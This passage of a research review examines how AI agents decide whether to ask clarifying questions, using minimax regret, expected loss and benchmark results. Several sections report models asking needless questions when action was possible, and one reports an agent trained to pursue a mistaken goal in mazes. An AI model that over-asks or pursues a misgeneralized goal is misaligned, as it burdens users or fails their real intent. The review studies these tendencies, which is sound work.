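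Their alternative is to let an adversary choose the mazes that give the agent the highest regret. The agent can see the whole maze, so some policy is optimal in every maze and the smallest possible max regret is 0. A policy within ε of this minimum has an average regret of at most ε in any mixture of the mazes, including the one it meets after training. This proves their main theorem, that a mouse trained this way can't lose more than ε by pursuing the wrong goal. The adversary finds the distinguishing mazes without anyone specifying the wrong goal, because those are the mazes where the mouse does badly.

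They tested this in three tasks and varied the share of distinguishing mazes from 0.001% to 10%.

| Task | Mistaken goal | Share at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese, usually in the corner | go to the corner | about 10% |
| Find the cheese, usually on a dish | go to the dish | about 1% |
| Collect keys to open chests | collect more keys than the chests need | about 10% |

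In the corner task, every regret-based method worked when 1% of the mazes were distinguishing, and some worked at lower shares. The best combination worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share the researchers tried. It used an adversary that edits mazes, and it had access to the value of the highest possible reward in each one.

In practice, a system has to estimate that highest reward, for example from the best result so far. Training with the same adversary worked less well when regret was estimated, and in the keys task it did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely achieved a high reward by luck when there were few chests, so the system underestimated how much better it could have done. An adversary also can't choose mazes that it never encounters. When none of the training mazes were distinguishing, regret-based training helped only if the adversary's edits could create distinguishing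 ones.

Maximin would be a worse rule for the adversary than minimax regret. If a maze has no route to the cheese, every policy earns 0, so an adversary that minimizes reward can keep choosing such mazes even though the mouse learns nothing from them. An adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to choose them, because their regret is 0.

This use of minimax regret doesn't tell a system when to stop asking about preferences. In elicitation, the reward function is unknown and the adversary chooses the w that makes an action look worst, whereas here the adversary chooses the situation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward for the true goal in every maze, including the rare distinguishing ones, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. If the rewards came from a model trained on human comparisons, the adversary could find situations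 that the comparisons never covered, and people would have to judge them. The adversary could therefore help decide what to ask about next, but to decide when to stop, developers would still need a tolerance, a value for people's time or a standard for what is good enough.

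## How language-model agents decide whether to ask

Each of the three rules needs a list of options and some idea of what the person might want. For a robot arm or a transplant policy, researchers supply both. A language-model agent that receives the request "book me a flight to London" has to work out for itself which flights to consider, which features might matter to this person and, if it uses expected loss, how likely each preference is.

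### How people decide whether to ask

People face the same problem. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, ran two experiments on when they ask for clarification.

In the first, 125 participants imagined situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. They could list every drink, list only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, or ask what the customer was looking for. The researchers varied how sure participants could be of the customer's taste and whether the bar had four drinks or eight. With eight drinks, participants asked more often when they were unsure. With four, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and unsure participants tended to list everything instead.

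The researchers explain this with expected regret, which is the expected loss of the best action available without asking. Let ε be the probability that the customer wants the less likely kind of drink, and δ the loss from reciting the whole list. A short answer is worth 1 if it fits and 0 if it doesn't, so naming only the likelier kind has an expected regret of ε. Listing everything always has a regret of δ. The better of the two has an expected regret of min(ε, δ), and the model's probability of asking is

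P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ × (min(ε, δ) − c))),

where c works like the cost of asking and τ controls how sharply people respond to regret. The average fitted values are 0.49 for ε when participants were unsure and 0.17 when they were fairly sure, 0.32 for δ with eight drinks and 0.11 with four, 3.6 for τ and 0.18 for c. Putting these into the formula gives:

| | Fairly sure of the customer's taste | Unsure |
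|---|---|---|
| Four drinks | regret 0.11, asks 44% of the time | regret 0.11, asks 44% of the time |
| Eight drinks | regret 0.17, asks 49% of the time | regret 0.32, asks 62% of the time |

Uncertainty makes no difference with four drinks because listing them all is always an easy way out.

The model fits the rate of questions well, and versions that ignored either cost or uncertainty fitted significantly worse. However, it fits the full set of responses poorly. For example, participants who had no idea what the customer wanted tended to name whichever kind of drink the description had mentioned last, which is unrelated to regret.

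The second experiment, with 120 participants, was about instructions. In one scenario a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. In others a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take each action. The rating for asking was about 20 points higher with some uncertainty than with none, but more uncertainty didn't raise it further. It was about 4 points higher when a mistake would be more serious.

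This pattern looks a little more like minimax regret than expected loss. Opening the wrong cabinet is equally bad whether there are two cabinets or three, so maximum regret stays the same, while the expected regret of a guess rises from a half to two thirds of that loss. But a sharp enough threshold on expected regret would produce the same ratings, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two rules. Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted their model only to the first experiment. They note that the loss from a tediously long answer and the loss from a broken door have no obvious common unit.

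### Expected loss with the model's own probabilities

*Value of Information* applies the expected-loss rule to language models. At each turn, the agent works as follows:

1. The model writes a few candidate questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as yes or no.
2. It assigns a probability to each thing the person might want.
3. For each candidate question, it predicts how a person with each of those wants would answer.
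4. For each possible answer, it estimates the probabilities again. The agent then calculates how much the answer would improve the final choice on average.
5. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting its cost. If no question is worth more than it costs, the agent stops and acts.

This is the one-step calculation of Chajewska and colleagues, with a language model's estimates in place of patient records.

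The researchers tested it on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025 and much weaker than current models. In the first task, the agent had to guess an animal from a list of 100, and a correct guess was worth 1. In the second, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. In the third, it saw five of a person's earlier flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the person would prefer. In the last, it shopped online from instructions that lacked details such as size or colour.

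The alternatives were to ask nothing, ask a fixed number of questions, let the model decide when to stop, or ask until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. The researchers tried several settings of the fixed number and the threshold and compared their method with the best. They reported that it did at least as well in 18 of 20 conditions. This count is slightly generous, because their tables show a baseline ahead in five, two of them by 0.02 or less. Even so, their method needed no tuning, whereas the best threshold changed with the task and the penalty for asking a question.

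The calculation's main advantage over a confidence threshold is that it includes the stakes. In one medical case, the model was 90% confident of the wrong diagnosis after nine questions, so a 90% threshold would have stopped it there. The estimated value of another question was 0.70, well above the 0.05 penalty for asking it, so the agent continued and reached the right diagnosis after 13 questions. In an animal game with the same penalty per question, the agent stopped at 55% confidence after eight questions and guessed correctly, while the threshold method would have asked 17 questions.

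The method did worse when the penalty for each question was high. With Gemini and a penalty of 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96 on the combined animal and medical task, while asking nothing scored 0. If the model's probabilities were accurate, the method should do at least as well on average as asking nothing, because the agent asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. Unless the result was due to chance, the model overestimated the value of the answers. Both models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

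Wrong probabilities can also make an agent ask too little. Suppose 30% of people have w = 0 and the rest have w = 1. Asking "A or B?" is then worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. If the model estimates that only 2% of people have w = 0, it calculates a value of 0.12, which is less than the 0.5 penalty for asking, so it takes plan A without asking. Somebody also has to supply the utilities. The agent asked more about diseases than their difficulty alone would justify because the researchers had made a diagnosis worth ten times as much as identifying an animal.

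Leaving the whole decision to the model is probably worse. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models moved further from the policy with the highest expected utility as the penalty for wrong answers increased. They would have done better by following their own stated confidence. This is a good reason to have a separate program do the arithmetic, as in the experiment above, even if the model supplies the probabilities.

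### Acting when the answer can't matter

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, use a rule that doesn't require probabilities. The agent should act if some action is acceptable under every preference the person might have. It should ask if each possible preference allows an acceptable action but no single action is acceptable under all of them. If no action meets the person's fixed requirements, asking about preferences won't help, so the agent should propose the least burdensome change to those requirements.

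If "acceptable" means "optimal", this is minimax regret with a tolerance of zero. Regret is never negative, and an action is optimal under w exactly when its regret under w is zero. An action is therefore optimal for every w in the feasible set F exactly when its maximum regret over F is zero, and such an action exists exactly when MMR(F) = 0. With the three plans, the agent has to ask "A or B?" before it can act.

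A tolerance of zero is very strict. If w could be anywhere from 0.37 up, plan A could lose at most 0.08, but the agent would still have to ask. (In some of the tasks, any action that meets the stated requirements is acceptable. The rule is then the guaranteed-value form of satisficing.)

One of the tasks has four people choosing among four apartments. Each person ranks the apartments, and the group wants the one whose worst ranking is highest. Apartment 1 wins because nobody ranks it below third, while each of the others is somebody's last choice. If the agent doesn't know whether the first person prefers apartment 1 or apartment 3, it should still choose apartment 1, which wins either way. If it doesn't know whether that person prefers apartment 1 or apartment 2, it should ask, because the winner depends on the answer. Both cases lack one comparison by the same person, so an agent that asks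 whenever something is missing would ask an unnecessary question in the first case.

The main test had 4,320 tasks of this kind, which involved apartments, meeting times, allocating objects and matching two groups. In half of them, the agent already had enough information to act. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.57% of tasks, and 303 of its 321 errors were in tasks where it should have acted. It was wrong in 14% of those tasks and in under 1% of the rest. Claude 5 Sonnet made 551 errors, 468 of them in tasks where it should have acted.

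These models err toward asking, which is safer because a needless question usually takes a few seconds and a wrong action can do lasting harm. But half of the tasks allowed immediate action, and an agent that often asked during such tasks would quickly tire people. A model that tends to ask also can't necessarily tell when an answer matters. Astra handled both versions of a task correctly in 85.56% of pairs.

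The instructions for how to answer also changed the decisions. On 2,160 of the tasks, the researchers compared the original instructions with a version that spelled out each field of the answer and a version that also requested evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference.

| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude 5 Sonnet | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: right decision | 92.6% | 85.7% | 92.1% |
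| Explicit format: right decision | 94.6% | 90.6% | 95.8% |
| Explicit format and evidence: right decision | 97.6% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| Original: decision and details right | 50.8% | 32.2% | 50.8% |
| Explicit format: decision and details right | 94.4% | 87.1% | 95.8% |
| Explicit format and evidence: decision and details right | 97.5% | 91.8% | 97.0% |

The low figures for details under the original instructions are partly due to the test itself. Those instructions didn't consistently explain how to write the answer, and none of Astra's responses to impossible requests passed the check, although it recognised every such request as impossible. The answer format is less likely to explain the change in decisions, because a program could already read all of Astra's original answers. It makes sense that writing out the best action under each preference helps, since that is most of the work of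 checking for zero max regret. A simple reminder that asking was possible made little difference once the format was explicit.

Current models can apply a strict form of minimax regret fairly reliably when the task states every option. But the preference tasks leave out only one comparison, so there are just two possible rankings to check. A person who wants a flight to London has far more possible preferences, which nobody has listed.

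### Working out what the person might mean

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, test agents on requests with several possible meanings. The test stores a list of these meanings but doesn't show it to the agent. The agent asks questions in its own words, a simulated user replies, and the agent eventually commits to an answer. It scores 1 for the right meaning, minus penalties for the length of its messages and for problems such as asking again after the meaning is clear.

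"Regret" here means how far the agent falls short of a reference planner that is given the possible meanings and the questions that would distinguish them. The test averages this regret over the meanings, so it measures expected loss rather than worst-case regret.

On factual questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score. It found the right meaning 84% of the time, after an average of 1.4 turns, but its improvement over answering immediately was less than half the planner's. K2-Think V2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash had similar success rates, at 74% and 73%, but K2-Think took 4.1 turns on average and DeepSeek took 1.1. Because the score penalizes longer conversations, K2-Think scored −4.2, compared with 0.61 for DeepSeek. How bad K2-Think's score is depends on whether the penalty matches the burden a long conversation places on a real person.

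Unclear answers led to more questions but not to better results. Llama 4 Maverick took 1.6 turns with cooperative users, 2.0 with vague ones and 2.5 with users who contradicted themselves, and was right about 77% of the time with each. Qwen 3.5 Flash went from 1.1 turns to 2.3 between cooperative and contradictory users, while its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. A rule that valued each answer according to how reliable the person seemed would probably have stopped earlier. (All these users were simulations by another language model, and the test can misclassify a useful question as an irrelevant one.)

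### Asking before it is too late

The rules so far compare asking now with acting now, but an agent on a long task can also start work and ask later. Gulati and colleagues give a simple limit on what a late answer can be worth. If C(t) is the share of the work so far that depends on the missing information and that the agent can't take back, then

value of answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

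Suppose an agent starts on plan A and asks "A or B?" after half of the plan has become irreversible. With a uniform prior, the answer was worth 1.125 at the start and is now worth at most about 0.56. If asking reduces the payoff by 0.8, the agent should have asked at the start but shouldn't ask now.

How quickly an answer loses its value depends on what is missing. On the tool-using benchmark described earlier, a missing goal had to be supplied almost immediately, but a missing input, such as which data source to use, was useful for longer. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.57 with full instructions and 0.33 if the input never arrived. It was 0.46 if the input arrived 10% of the way through the work, 0.36 at the halfway point and 0.25 at 90%. A very late answer may disrupt the work, since 0.25 is lower than the result with no input, but that figure comes from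 only 28 combinations of task and model.

The pattern was weaker on other benchmarks. In code repair, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still did much better than agents that never learned it (0.71 against 0.46). In simulated office work, it made no clear difference when the agents learned the goal, perhaps because they seldom succeeded even with full instructions.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models from late 2025 decide when to ask, in 100 sessions of office work each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, and its first question came halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. None of them asked at the start, when questions about goals had been most valuable on the tool-using tasks. But the sessions used the benchmark where timing mattered least, so they don't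 show how much the delay hurt performance.

### Training a model to ask

Several groups have trained models to decide when to ask, usually with a reward for gaining information. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a separate small model that monitors an agent's tool use and can ask the user a question after each step. The model's reward for asking is how much the answer raises the probability it assigns to the user's true goal, and its reward for staying silent is zero. On simulated customer-service tasks, adding this model raised success by 3.7% on average across five agents and added only 0.3 steps.

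The choice of reward greatly affected how much the small model asked. In one comparison, it asked 4.2 questions per task before training and its success rate was 14.9%, slightly below the 15.4% without any questions. After training, it asked 1.3 questions per task and its success rate was 17.8%. When training instead rewarded questions that another language model rated highly, success fell to 13.2%, so highly rated questions aren't necessarily useful. These are small differences on 165 tasks, though. Like the score that Bıyık and colleagues' robots use, the first reward measures information rather than its value to the decision. It also ignores the person's time, so asking any question with a positive expected gain scores higher than not asking.

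*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) adds a direct incentive to ask at the right time. Its method, CIGAsk, trains the model on questions labelled ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. A second reward measures how much the user's reply helps a fixed copy of the model predict the right answer.

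On questions about financial tables, a trained model with 7 billion parameters asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. A similar model that was only prompted asked on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones, which is worse than chance at telling them apart. Only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so about three in five of the trained model's clarifying questions would still be unnecessary. The labels also give every ambiguity equal weight, so the model doesn't learn to ask more when a mistake would do more harm.

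Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, train on the size of the loss directly, although their agent decides how many tools to use, not whether to question a person. The system considers the tools in order of estimated relevance and stops when it expects that more tools won't be worth their cost. For each possible stopping point in past tasks, the researchers calculate

gap = payoff from stopping now − best payoff from continuing.

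The sign of the gap shows which decision is right, and its size is the loss from making the wrong one. Training weights each error by that loss, so a mistake that loses 0.5 counts ten times as much as one that loses 0.05. The total regret of a stopping policy on a task provably equals the sum of these weighted errors. In customer-service tasks, the trained policy gave the agent an average of 4.4 tools instead of 7, with about the same success.

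This is the expected-loss rule in a form that a model can learn without stating any probabilities, and it should work for questions too. That would require records of tasks where the benefit of each further answer is known, which are harder to collect than records of which tools a task required. Feng and colleagues' system also chooses all its tools before it sees any results, whereas a good questioner uses each answer to choose the next question.

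### Minimax regret remains untested on these agents

As of December 2026, no published test appears to have a language-model agent use minimax regret with a tolerance above zero to decide when to stop asking. Li and colleagues test whether models recognise when regret is zero, and they distinguish this from a general minimax regret policy, which can accept a compromise.

The closest experiment is probably *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a simulation of a shopping agent with a sponsor. The customer says which of two features matters more, and the program calculates the maximum regret of each purchase over all weights that fit the answer. It certifies a purchase if its maximum regret is at most 0.05, and otherwise asks a second, neutral question. In 60% of the cases that began with a targeted question, the program needed the second one. The average regret was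 then 0.0008, the same as when it asked the neutral question at once, so the certificate brought no improvement. The calculation also relies on an exact utility function and an honest answer, and an agent with a real customer can't count on either.

A language-model agent would also have to write the feasible set. If it leaves out the person's true preference, the guarantee fails, as it does after a wrong answer. If it adds a preference under which plan A loses 50, it has to ask unless its tolerance is at least 50, however unlikely that preference is. With a probability of 0.1%, the same preference would add only 0.05 to plan A's expected loss. Minimax regret is therefore more sensitive than expected loss to far-fetched preferences, which a language model can generate in large numbers.

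If the model leaves out an option, an agent using either minimax regret or expected loss may stop asking too early. For example, if the model leaves out plan B, plan A's maximum regret appears to be 1.5 instead of 6, and its expected loss under a uniform prior appears to be 0.14 instead of 1.125.

Satisficing needs less from the model. If the person says that any direct flight under $400 that lands before noon will do, the agent can check each flight it finds against that standard, and it doesn't matter if it misses a better one. Some of Li and colleagues' tasks work like this, but the prompts for those tasks already state the requirements. A person who only asks for a flight to London hasn't set an aspiration level, so the agent has to ask for one or guess.
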